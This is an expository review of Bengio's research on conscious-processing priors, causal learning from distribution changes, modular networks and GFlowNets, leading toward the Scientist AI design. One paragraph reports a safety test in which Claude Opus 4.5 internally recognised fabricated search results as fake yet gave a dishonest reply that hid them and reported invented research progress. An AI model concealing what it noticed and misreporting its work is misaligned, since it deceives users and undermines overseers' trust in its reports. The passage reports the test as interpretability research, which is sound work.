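Goyal and Bengio also distinguished knowledge of how the world works from the methods used to reason with it. Exact inference in a factor graph is often intractable. Amortized inference is fast, but it adapts less easily than exact inference when the rules change. The 2025 design for Scientist AI similarly separates the world model from the inference machine.

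They were less sure that a learner could do without agency. They wrote that observation alone might not be enough, and that a learner might have to act in its environment to discover what causes what. Their sketch of such a learner includes a policy that generates goals, which are intentions to change particular variables. An AI that never experiments has to give up this source of knowledge or rely on people to run the experiments.

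### The debate with Gary Marcus

On December 23, 2019, Bengio debated the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in Montreal. Marcus had argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail to learn rules that hold for every input. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones in training. The last digit is always 0, so training leaves the weight on that digit undetermined, like the weights on the black corners of the MNIST pictures. When the network then receives 1111, it tends to answer 1110. A person would guess the rule "repeat the number" and apply it to odd numbers as well. Marcus favored hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit operations on symbols and variables, and he wanted to build in more of this structure from the start.

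Bengio's lecture had named many of the same gaps, including reasoning and generalization to new combinations of familiar parts. The two disagreed mainly about the remedy. Bengio wanted to extend deep learning with attention instead of putting symbolic logic on top of a neural network. In his revised paper, he had warned that such a combination might fail because it could lose the ability to handle uncertainty and context. It could also lose the benefit of distributed representations, in which similar concepts have similar patterns of numbers, so that what a network learns about one carries over to the others.

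Attention provides something like a variable. A query selects whichever element has a matching key, so the same computation can work on many different inputs, much as a function in a program accepts different arguments. But Goyal and Bengio acknowledged that existing networks still lacked discrete types, all-or-nothing choices of arguments and the ability to reason about which pieces of knowledge to combine. So they conceded much of Marcus's complaint. Symbolic methods can also handle uncertainty. Goyal and Bengio cited Markov networks, which apply probabilistic rules to variables, but objected that these do not use distributed representations and other strengths of deep learning.

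### A workspace that nobody designed

In 2020 Goyal and Bengio argued that more data and computation would be important but insufficient without additional inductive biases. They also acknowledged that enough data can make up for a missing inductive bias, though it may take exponentially more, and they listed larger networks among the other ways to close the gap with human cognition. Gurnee and colleagues have since found something like a workspace in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, although nobody built one into the architecture (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

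They looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. At each layer, a language model represents its current position in the text as a long vector, and a fixed matrix, W_U, turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token, meaning a word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the vector h_ℓ at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ, and used it to read the earlier layer:

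softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm function rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Averaging over prompts separates concepts the model could talk about in general from those that affect its words only in a single context. Gurnee and colleagues call the result the J-space. At any moment it contains about 25 active token directions, which account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal state.

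For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contained "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions with an unstated intermediate step, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Removing the ten most active directions across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on these questions to nearly zero but had little effect on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text.

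The division between deliberate and automatic processing also resembled the one in global workspace theory. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model labeled a Spanish passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in the passage's language. But when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this interpretation. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, note that the workspace appeared even though training did not explicitly promote it. They also point to differences from the brain, where recurrent activity keeps a thought going. The original study comes from the company that makes the models, but in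 the commentary Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of its findings on a model with publicly available weights.

This weakens the case for imposing a workspace on a network that learns from very large amounts of text, but it does not show that a network could do without the assumption behind the workspace. The models already used attention, and their training text consisted largely of sentences that relate a few concepts at a time, so the data may have supplied much of the prior. Bengio had recommended testing the idea without language in 2017 for this reason. He wanted to know whether the training objective alone could lead a system to high-level concepts, which experiments on language models cannot show.

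They also do not settle the dispute with Marcus. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, the same replacement worked each time, as it would if the model were using a variable. But across similar tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, replacements succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. The method may miss concepts that take more than one token to name. It also produces a flat list of concepts and cannot show how the model relates them, so it gives no direct evidence of a sparse factor graph.

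Bengio had hoped that a system with a small conscious state would find it easier to explain itself in words. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about the company. Its J-space, which holds concepts in a form the model can put into words, contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests it had recognized the deception. Its reply was still dishonest, because it did not mention these results and reported invented research progress instead.

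## Learning cause and effect from changes in the data, 2019 to 2021

A learner that has found useful concepts still has to work out which of them cause which, and it often cannot do this from observation alone. In 2019, Bengio and his colleagues proposed using changes in the data as evidence, although researchers usually treat these changes as a nuisance because a model trained under the old conditions starts to make mistakes. For example, if the weather changes and people's habits stay the same, the resulting shift in the data can reveal which variable is the cause.

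### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

The proposal rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which Bernhard Schölkopf, Dominik Janzing, Jonas Peters and others had developed over the previous decade. Janzing and Schölkopf expressed it mathematically in *Causal Inference Using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (2010), and all three researchers wrote a textbook on the subject, *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017). The economist Trygve Haavelmo had made a similar assumption much earlier.

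Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, the mechanisms that produce a system's variables neither influence nor inform one another. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the first part with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' mix of altitudes differs between the two countries, and so does the joint distribution of altitude and temperature. But altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both, so P(temperature | altitude) carries over from one country to the other. P(altitude | temperature) does not, because it also depends on each country's mix of altitudes.

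The second part means that knowing one mechanism gives you no information about another. A precise version writes each mechanism as a string of bits and requires that compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. Then no other way of splitting up the joint distribution has a shorter description than the causal one, apart from small constants. A prior that favors short theories, like Scientist AI's, might therefore lean toward the correct causal direction even where the likelihoods are equal. Nobody can compute the shortest description in general, so this is more a justification for the prior than a method.

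The principle can also be tested. If a program learns to predict an effect from its cause, extra examples of the cause alone should not help, because the distribution of the cause contains no information about the mechanism. If the program learns to predict a cause from its effect, extra examples of the effect may help. Schölkopf, Janzing, Peters and colleagues found results consistent with this in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012).

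The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. This holds only if one describes the world in the right variables. For example, when a finger pushes a cube off a table, two objects change position, but many pixels change in a video of the scene.

### The meta-transfer objective

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) turned this hypothesis into a way to learn the direction of a causal arrow. In one of their examples, rain causes people to open umbrellas. To use invented figures, suppose it rains 20 percent of the time, and people have an umbrella open 90 percent of the time when it rains and 10 percent when it doesn't. A rainy season then raises the chance of rain to 60 percent, but people's umbrella habits stay the same.

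| Model | Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain causes umbrellas | P(rain) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| | P(umbrella given rain) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | P(umbrella given no rain) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Umbrellas cause rain | P(umbrella) | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| | P(rain given umbrella) | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| | P(rain given no umbrella) | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Both models fit the old data perfectly, and both can be adjusted to fit the new data perfectly. The adjustment requires changing one number in the correct model and three in the reverse model.

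If A and B can each take N values, P(A) has N − 1 free parameters and P(B | A) has N(N − 1). When only P(A) changes, the factorization P(A)P(B | A) needs new values for N − 1 parameters, while the reverse, P(B)P(A | B), needs new values for all N² − 1. For N = 10, that means 9 parameters instead of 99. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the parameters of an unchanged, correctly learned mechanism receive an average gradient of zero, so training leaves them roughly where they are. The researchers therefore expected the correct model to need fewer new examples.

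To use this as a training signal, they first train both models on plenty of data. They then change P(A) without telling the learner what happened, and give each model a short series of new examples. The models keep training as the examples arrive, and each gets a score that multiplies the probabilities it gave them along the way:

L(A→B) = P(a₁, b₁; θ₁) × P(a₂, b₂; θ₂) × … × P(a_T, b_T; θ_T)

Here θ_t stands for the model's parameters at step t. A model that adapts quickly soon gives the new examples high probabilities, so it gets a higher score. The series has to be short because both models eventually adapt.

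The learner's belief about the direction is a single number γ, the structural parameter. The sigmoid function, σ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ)), turns it into the probability that A causes B. The regret is the negative logarithm of the two scores' average, weighted by this belief:

R = −log [σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)]

Its gradient has a simple form:

∂R/∂γ = σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A)

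The second term, σ(γ + Δ), is the posterior probability that A causes B, with σ(γ) as the prior and the two scores as likelihoods. Each update therefore moves the belief toward this posterior. Suppose γ is 0, so the belief is 0.5, and the new examples give Δ = 2. The posterior is then 0.88 and the gradient is −0.38, so a step of size 1 raises γ to 0.38 and the belief to 0.59. The learner repeats the process after another change in P(A).

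Bengio and colleagues compared the two models over 10,000 simulated changes with N = 10. The correct model adapted faster, and the gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples. When they trained γ, the belief rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 within 500 changes for both N = 10 and N = 100. The method also found the right direction for continuous variables, including pairs in which the effect was a randomly drawn curve of the cause plus noise. For those pairs, other methods can often find the direction without any change in the data, because a reverse model with additive noise usually won't fit. Those methods fail when the relation is a straight line and the noise is Gaussian, but the meta-transfer method succeeded there too.

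The paper also claims, incorrectly, that the belief converges to 1 whenever the correct model has the higher average log score. For example, if the correct model scores four times as high as the wrong one after half of the changes and one third as high after the other half, its average log score is higher, but the belief settles at 7/12, or about 0.58, where the average gradient is zero. The proof assumes that the weighted average of the two scores is never below the wrong model's score, which is false whenever the wrong model scores higher. This case evidently did not arise in the experiments.

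### When the causal model adapts more slowly

In all of these experiments, the change was to the cause. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, asked what happens when the effect changes instead. They also objected to the parameter count as an explanation, because the usual guarantees for gradient training do not depend on how many parameters have to change. After T steps, the average error is at most

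(‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / c + cB²) / (2√T)

where θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the best setting for the new data, c sets the step size and B limits the size of the gradients. The models differ mainly in the first term, the squared distance that the parameters have to travel.

Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the cause changes, this squared distance is at least N times as large for the reverse model as for the correct one. We can check this in the umbrella example using the changes in log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], which is essentially how these models store probabilities. The squared changes add up to 3.2 for the correct model and 8.3 for the reverse.

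When the effect changes, either model can have the advantage. Suppose someone hands open umbrellas to a random 26 percent of people, whatever the weather, and takes everyone else's away. In the correct model, P(umbrella given rain) changes from 0.90 to 0.26 and P(umbrella given no rain) from 0.10 to 0.26. In the reverse model, P(umbrella) stays at 0.26, but P(rain given umbrella) changes from 0.69 to 0.20 and P(rain given no umbrella) from 0.03 to 0.20. Two numbers change in each model, but the sum of the squared changes in log-odds is 11.8 for the correct model and 9.7 for the reverse, so the reverse model starts closer to its target.

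Le Priol and colleagues also found, in simulations with N = 20, that the reverse model adapted faster after changes to the effect. They drew random distributions in the same way as the 2019 experiments. The correct model had a larger lead after changes to the cause, so it still adapted faster on average over an even mixture of the two kinds of change.

They found another problem with the 2019 test data. Its random distributions tend to be more even for the effect than for the cause, so the causal direction was detectable in principle without any change in the data. When they drew distributions that treat cause and effect alike, the correct model had only a slight lead after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent lead after changes to the effect. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) likewise reports that causal models adapted only slightly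 faster than other modular models, although training did concentrate updates on the modules that an intervention had affected.

Fast adaptation is therefore a useful clue to cause and effect if changes mostly affect causes. A learner that doesn't know what changed cannot check this condition, so it would help to work out which variable someone intervened on.

### More variables and unknown interventions

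Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, did this for graphs with more than two variables. The learner keeps a separate belief σ(γᵢⱼ) for each possible arrow from variable j to variable i, and a small neural network for each variable's mechanism. Training cycles through three phases:

1. **Fit the mechanisms.** The learner draws graphs at random according to its beliefs and trains the networks on ordinary data. Each network receives only the variables that the drawn graph lists as direct causes.
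2. **Score the graphs.** Someone intervenes on one variable without saying which. The learner guesses that it is the variable whose values its networks now predict much worse than before. It then draws more graphs and scores them by how well they predict all the other variables.
3. **Update the beliefs.** An arrow becomes more probable if the graphs that contain it made better predictions.

The third phase uses a gradient estimate from the meta-transfer paper:

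gᵢⱼ = Σₖ (σ(γᵢⱼ) − cᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) Lᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ / Σₖ Lᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

Here cᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is 1 if the k-th graph contains the arrow and 0 if it doesn't, and Lᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is that graph's score for variable i. If the belief is 0.5, and one graph with the arrow scores 3 while another without it scores 1, the gradient estimate is (−0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / 4 = −0.25. A step down this gradient raises the belief. Because each arrow has its own number, the learner doesn't have to list all the graphs.

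Ke and colleagues counted the wrong arrows in the final graph, taking the worst of five runs, and compared the results with five earlier methods:

| Graph | Variables | Wrong arrows, Ke and colleagues | Wrong arrows, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (a small medical network) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sachs (protein signaling) | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Chain | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Tree-like | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Twelve causes of one effect | 13 | 0 | 2 |
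| Fully connected | 13 | 7 | 16 |

The conditions were favorable, because even for the published networks the data came from a simulator that allowed interventions on every variable. Each intervention affected one variable and then ended, and the learner always saw the values of all the variables. Two of the earlier methods were also designed for observational data alone. With three variables, the learner correctly guessed which one had changed 95 percent of the time, but with eight it was right only 71 percent of the time. For larger networks, Ke and colleagues gave the learner part of the graph and asked it to fill in the rest. It recovered 37 of 40 missing arrows in a network with 37 variables and 46 arrows, and 45 of 50 in one with 48 variables and 84 arrows. They note that no theorem guarantees that a learner can identify the true graph when it does not know the interventions.

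### Finding the variables themselves

These methods start from a list of variables, but a camera supplies only pixels, so the learner has to find the rain and the umbrellas before it can work out which causes which. Much of the research on this problem used variants of the variational autoencoder, trained without labels, to disentangle the factors behind a set of pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the models and the data.

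The simplest case has two factors, z₁ and z₂, that are independent and follow the same bell curve. Define two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each of them mixes both of the original factors. A generator that first converts u back into z produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. A learner therefore can't determine from unlabeled pictures, however many it has, whether the "real" factors are z or u. Locatello and colleagues extend this to any independent factors with a probability density by converting each factor to a bell curve, rotating all of them together, and converting back. There are infinitely many such rotations, and so infinitely many tangled alternatives. The theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect it to extend to dependent ones.

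They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of pictures. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and its main setting together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random numbers that started each run. Researchers could not reliably pick out the good runs without labels. A representation with a higher score also did not reliably let a second program learn from fewer examples, although this expected benefit had been one of the main arguments for disentanglement.

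Changes in the data can provide some of the missing information. In a final experiment for the meta-transfer paper, Bengio and colleagues mixed a cause and its effect by a 45-degree rotation, much like the one above, and gave the learner only the mixtures. The learner adjusted γ and the angle of its own rotation to reduce the regret after each change, and it found an angle that separated the two variables again. The angle was the only adjustable number in this encoder, whereas a network that processes images may have millions.

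Schölkopf and colleagues made this problem the center of a research agenda in 2021, under the name causal representation learning. They describe observations as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S are unknown causal variables and G is an unknown function that turns them into pixels or sounds. The first task is to recover the variables and their mechanisms from X. A second is to keep the mechanisms in separate modules that a system can reuse when conditions change. Bengio's group tried this in recurrent networks. A third is to build world models that can predict the effects of interventions, so that a system can simulate an action without taking it. Schölkopf's group warned that the variables a learner can recover depend on the interventions and changes it observes.

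### What it takes to recover latent causes

A representation is identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly has the same latent variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order and units. Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022) proved identifiability in *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* using pairs of observations taken just before and just after an unknown intervention. These pairs are informative because everything the intervention did not affect stays the same, but they are hard to obtain outside a simulator or a laboratory.

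Other results use separate data sets instead of matched pairs. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied the case where all relations are linear. In that case, one intervention on each latent variable is enough to determine the model, but if even one variable has no intervention, different models can fit the data equally well.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-authored, allows G to be a polynomial. If someone holds a valve at one setting and takes many pictures of the machine, the learner can look for a quantity that stays constant across these pictures and varies in the others. With interventions of this kind, it can recover the latent variables up to order and scale. If the interventions only shift a variable's distribution, the recovered variables may still be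 mixed with a few others. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) assumes no particular form for G or the mechanisms, but requires two different interventions on every latent variable, each of which cuts the variable off from its causes.

All of these guarantees depend on interventions on every latent variable, or on close substitutes for them. A system that only reads data others have recorded cannot carry out the interventions that are missing. Text may help in another way, because the people who wrote it have already named many of the variables, but none of these theorems covers that case.

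### From one graph to many theories

Scientist AI still requires theories to be causal, because it has to estimate the harm from actions that nobody has tried, but it no longer aims to settle on a single causal graph. The meta-transfer objective is meant to push the belief in one causal direction to certainty, which makes sense when the data will include as many changes as the learner needs. If some variables never change, several causal theories will still fit the data, and Scientist AI is supposed to keep all of them, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

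Ke and colleagues gave each arrow its own independent probability. Independent probabilities cannot represent such a posterior even for two variables. Suppose that, given the data, A is as likely to cause B as B is to cause A. If each arrow is drawn independently with probability 0.5, a quarter of the graphs will have no arrow, and another quarter will have both, which forms a loop. One remedy, as for the independent units in the Helmholtz machine, is to make the choices in sequence. From 2022, Bengio's group used GFlowNets to build causal graphs one arrow at a time.

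## Modular networks and whether their modules specialize, 2019 to 2022

An ordinary neural network stores what it has learned about many causal mechanisms in the same weights. When one mechanism changes, training the network on the change can disturb knowledge that is still correct. Researchers at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, therefore built networks from separate modules that exchange little information. They expected each module to learn one mechanism, because the world's mechanisms also operate mostly independently.

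*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two balls that move independently until they collide. To keep k unrelated processes fully separate, an ordinary recurrent network would have to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of its internal connections to exactly zero. With 600 units and six processes, that is 300,000 of 360,000 weights. The paper's network, RIMs, starts as six blocks of 100 units with no fixed connections between them.

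### One time step

Each module has its own weights and its own state, a list of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next. A step has four stages:

1. **Query the input.** Each module computes a query from its state and uses attention to read from the input. The input includes an extra "null" element made of zeros, which a module can attend to when nothing else is relevant to it.
2. **Select the active modules.** The network ranks the modules by how little attention they give to the null element and activates a fixed number from the top of the list.
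3. **Update.** Each active module combines what it read with its old state. Inactive modules keep their states exactly as they were.
4. **Communicate.** Each active module uses attention again, this time to read from the other modules, and adds the result to its state.

In symbols, module k reads the following from the input:

Aₖ = softmax(hₖWₖ(XWᵉ)ᵀ / √d) XWᵛ

Here hₖ is the state of module k, the rows of X are the input elements and the null element, and d is the length of a key. Each module has its own matrix Wₖ, which produces its query, while all modules share Wᵉ and Wᵛ, which produce the keys and values.

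Suppose four modules give the null element 10, 80, 30 and 60 percent of their attention, and the network activates two at a time. The first and third modules update their states, and the other two do not. The active modules can still read the inactive ones in the last stage, so an inactive module can serve as a memory.

Goyal and colleagues relied on an earlier argument that this kind of competition tends to make modules independent if independent mechanisms produced the data. One weakness is that the number of active modules is fixed in advance, even though the number of relevant mechanisms can change from moment to moment.

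### Tests under changed conditions

The main comparison was with the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network without separate modules. In the copying test, a network reads ten digits, waits through blank inputs and then has to repeat the digits. The wait lasted 50 steps in training and 200 in testing. In the image test, a network reads a handwritten digit one pixel at a time and has to name it. The training images were 14 × 14 pixels, and the test images were larger.

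| Network | Copying error after 200 blank steps | Accuracy at 16 × 16 | Accuracy at 19 × 19 | Accuracy at 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 0.00 | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| LSTM, 600 units | 3.56 | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Relational memory core (memory slots that exchange information at every step) | 0.13 | 89.6% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

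All four networks copied perfectly after the 50-step wait they had trained on. RIMs kept the most accuracy as the pictures grew, but this depended on the number of active modules. With five of six modules active, accuracy on 19 × 19 pictures was 43.1 percent, below the LSTM's.

The copying result is also weaker evidence for modularity than it first appears. In a separate set of runs, a network with only one 512-unit module had an error of just 0.2 after 200 blank steps. It had no competition or communication between modules, but it could use attention to read its own state, which suggests that attention accounts for much of the improvement over the LSTM. Networks with five and six modules, all active at every step, had errors of 1.7 and 0.7 respectively, so having several modules did not help by itself.

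Another experiment better isolates the effect of selection. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert controller from images of a simulated running robot, then disturbed the robot's joints during the test. The reward fell from 5,300 to 3,800 with three of six modules active, from 5,500 to 2,700 with all six active, and from 5,400 to 2,500 with the LSTM. The same modules were thus much more robust when only half of them updated at a time.

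In the bouncing-ball test, the networks trained on videos of four balls and then predicted the motion of six to eight, or the reverse. They received 15 real frames, then predicted the next 35 using their own predictions as input. RIMs predicted the motion more accurately than the LSTM, and increasing the LSTM from 256 to 512 units reduced the difference only slightly.

The researchers also used the balls to see what individual modules were doing. They cut the picture into six horizontal strips, gave each module one strip and allowed four modules to be active. Early in training, the active modules closely matched the positions of the four balls, but the match weakened as training went on. The researchers suggest this happened because predictable motion needs less attention. Even a perfect match would not have shown that a module had learned the mechanism of a particular ball, because each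 module received only one strip and a ball that moved between strips passed from one module to the next.

Finally, they replaced the LSTM in a standard game-playing program with RIMs and left the other settings unchanged. The RIMs version did better in 35 of the 41 Atari games for which they list scores, worse in five and equally well in one. Its score rose from 26,320 to 230,324 in *Demon Attack* but fell from 13,000 to 1,800 in *Kangaroo*. Without the competition for input, the program did substantially worse but still beat the LSTM. Nobody knows what the correct modules for an Atari game would be, so it is impossible to tell from these scores whether the network found them.

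### A shared workspace

In RIMs, each active module reads directly from the others. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaced these pairwise exchanges with a shared memory that has a few slots and is modeled on global workspace theory. At each time step, modules write to the memory, which then broadcasts its contents back to them.

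In the write step, each slot uses attention to collect information from the modules:

M ← softmax(MWᵠ(RWᵉ)ᵀ / √d) RWᵛ

The rows of M are the slots and the rows of R are the modules' states. Because the query comes from a slot's present contents, what the slot already holds affects what it takes in next. In one version, only the few modules with the highest scores may write. In the broadcast step, every module reads from the slots and adds the result to its state:

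hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value in slot j and sₖⱼ is the attention that module k gives that slot. With 100 modules, attention between all pairs takes 10,000 comparisons, while a workspace of eight slots takes 800 to write and 800 to broadcast. A slot can also combine information from several modules before passing it on.

Goyal and colleagues added the workspace to SCOFF, a later modular network from the same group, and used the bouncing balls again. They scored how well the network put different balls in different modules, using an index that is 1 for a perfect separation and about 0 for a random one.

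| Workspace slots | Separation of the balls |
|---|---|
| None (modules communicate in pairs) | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.35 |

This supports the idea that limited capacity encourages a division of labor, but only within a narrow range. Two slots were worse than no workspace, and ten were only slightly better. Using this index to choose the number of slots requires already knowing what the objects are.

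### Data with known rules

A modular network can score well without having specialized modules, perhaps because it is easier to train. To separate these explanations, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from rules that they knew. In the simplest task, the network receives two numbers and a label c that names a rule, and it has to compute

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

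Rule 1 might be 2x₁ + x₂, for example, and rule 2 might be x₁ − 3x₂. Other tasks used rules suited to attention or to recurrent networks. There were always as many modules as rules, so a network could devote one module to each. Its answer was the weighted sum of the modules' answers, ŷ = Σ pₘŷₘ, with weights pₘ that add up to 1. They compared four kinds of network with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

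| Network | What determines the weights |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, because there is only one large module |
| Modular | The numbers and the rule label, in a way the network has to learn |
| Modular-op | The rule label only, but the network has to learn which module to use for which rule |
| GT-Modular (for "ground truth") | A fixed assignment of one module to each rule |

Mittal and colleagues then measured two ways in which modules can fail. Collapse means that some modules go largely unused, and poor specialization means that modules do not keep to their own rules. For R equally common rules, one measure of each is

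Collapse = 1 − R × (the share of use of the least-used module)

Lack of specialization = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

I is mutual information, which here measures how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. Both measures run from 0, the best value, to 1. For four rules and four modules, they give:

| Arrangement | Collapse | Lack of specialization |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
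| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |

The researchers also measured how far a network was from the nearest one-to-one assignment, and whether its use of modules changed in step with how common the rules were.

The study covered about 20,000 networks trained on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. GT-Modular won most of the comparisons, both on familiar data and on inputs with a wider spread or a different length, so specialization helps when a network has it. The ordinary modular networks usually beat the monolithic ones, but often by a small margin. With few rules, a monolithic network sometimes did better.

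End-to-end training, which adjusts the modules and their weights together to improve the final answer, did not produce the one-to-one assignment. The learned networks specialized more than networks with random weights but far less than GT-Modular, and they left some modules underused. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. Modular-op did only slightly better, even though irrelevant inputs could not influence its choice of modules.

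The weighted sum suggests one cause of collapse. The correction to a module's answer is proportional to its weight pₘ, so a module that starts with a low weight improves slowly and may never catch up. Scoring networks on accuracy also doesn't directly reward specialization, because two networks that give the same answers get the same score even if one spreads each rule over several modules.

Mittal and colleagues showed that a modular design and better scores, the only evidence most earlier experiments had offered, are not enough to establish specialization. Their results do not directly show that RIMs fail to specialize, because their networks were untuned, their rules were simple and free of noise, and they used weighted sums in which every module can contribute, whereas RIMs activate only a few.

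### Experts in language models

Some large language models, called mixture-of-experts models, now select modules in a similar way. A router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Researchers still disagree about what these experts specialize in. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that they perform narrow operations, such as handling parts of words in early layers and retrieving knowledge about a subject in deeper ones. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues instead that a "standing committee" of experts serves every subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that experts do not correspond to the subsets of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources, though they may divide the text in some other way.

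Other measurements show partial preferences. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56 percent of the experts in a Qwen model favored either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified experts with an unusually large share of neurons tied to one domain. The share of text these experts received was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for that domain than for others, which is still far from one expert per domain. Natural text doesn't come with a list of the rules that produced it, so these studies cannot test whether experts match causal mechanisms in the way that Mittal and colleagues could with synthetic data.

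### From modular networks to modular theories

Scientist AI also aims for modular knowledge, but its modules are in its theories. In the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, each theory is a causal graph with a separate mechanism for each statement. The form of the theories keeps these mechanisms separate, and people can read them.

The networks themselves need not have this structure. The 2025 paper suggests building the long-term design on GFlowNets and proposes fine-tuning an existing frontier model as a near-term guardrail. Neither approach requires RIMs or a shared workspace. The safety argument that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 depends on how the data are represented and how the network is trained, not on dividing the network into modules.

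Writing theories as separate statements makes it easier to see how a system has divided up the world but does not ensure that the division is right. A network still has to generate the theories. In the 2022 experiments, training for accurate answers did not recover the right division, even when the network had exactly one module for each rule.

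## Generative flow networks, from molecule search to general method, 2021 to 2022

Chemists looking for new drugs test molecules in batches of hundreds or thousands, using the laboratory results from each batch to choose the next. They choose molecules using a score that is only a quick approximation of what matters. The score may come from a simulation of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and a molecule that binds well in the simulation can still fail in cells or animals. Similar molecules tend to fail for the same reasons, so a thousand good molecules of many kinds are more likely to include one that works than a thousand variations on the one with the highest score.

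Reinforcement learning, which trains a program to take steps that lead to a high reward, suits this problem badly because the ideal program would build the single best molecule every time. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods, the family that includes HMC, are designed to produce variety. They start from one molecule and repeatedly make small random changes, and in the long run they visit each molecule in proportion to its score. But this can take a very long time if the good molecules form separate groups with only bad ones in between.

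Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, proposed the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, as an alternative. Yoshua Bengio was one of the co-authors. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, and training aims to make the probability of each finished object x proportional to its reward:

P(x) = R(x) / Z

A GFlowNet is trained to sample each object x with probability P(x) = R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the object's reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. A molecule with a reward of 8 should therefore turn up twice as often as one with a reward of 4. Bayes' rule has the same form if x is a theory and R(x) is its prior times its likelihood, since Z is then P(data) and P(x) is the posterior. Training requires the rewards only of the objects used in training, not a sum over all possible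 objects, so a method for finding drugs could also sample theories.

### Flows and the order of construction

A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time. Each partly built object is a state, and a sequence of states from the empty object to a finished one is a trajectory. One can picture probability as water running through a network of pipes. An amount Z enters at the empty object, and each finished object drains an amount equal to its reward. Everywhere in between, as much water flows out of a state as flows in:

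Σ F(s → s′) over all states s that lead to s′ = Σ F(s′ → s″) over all states s″ that follow s′

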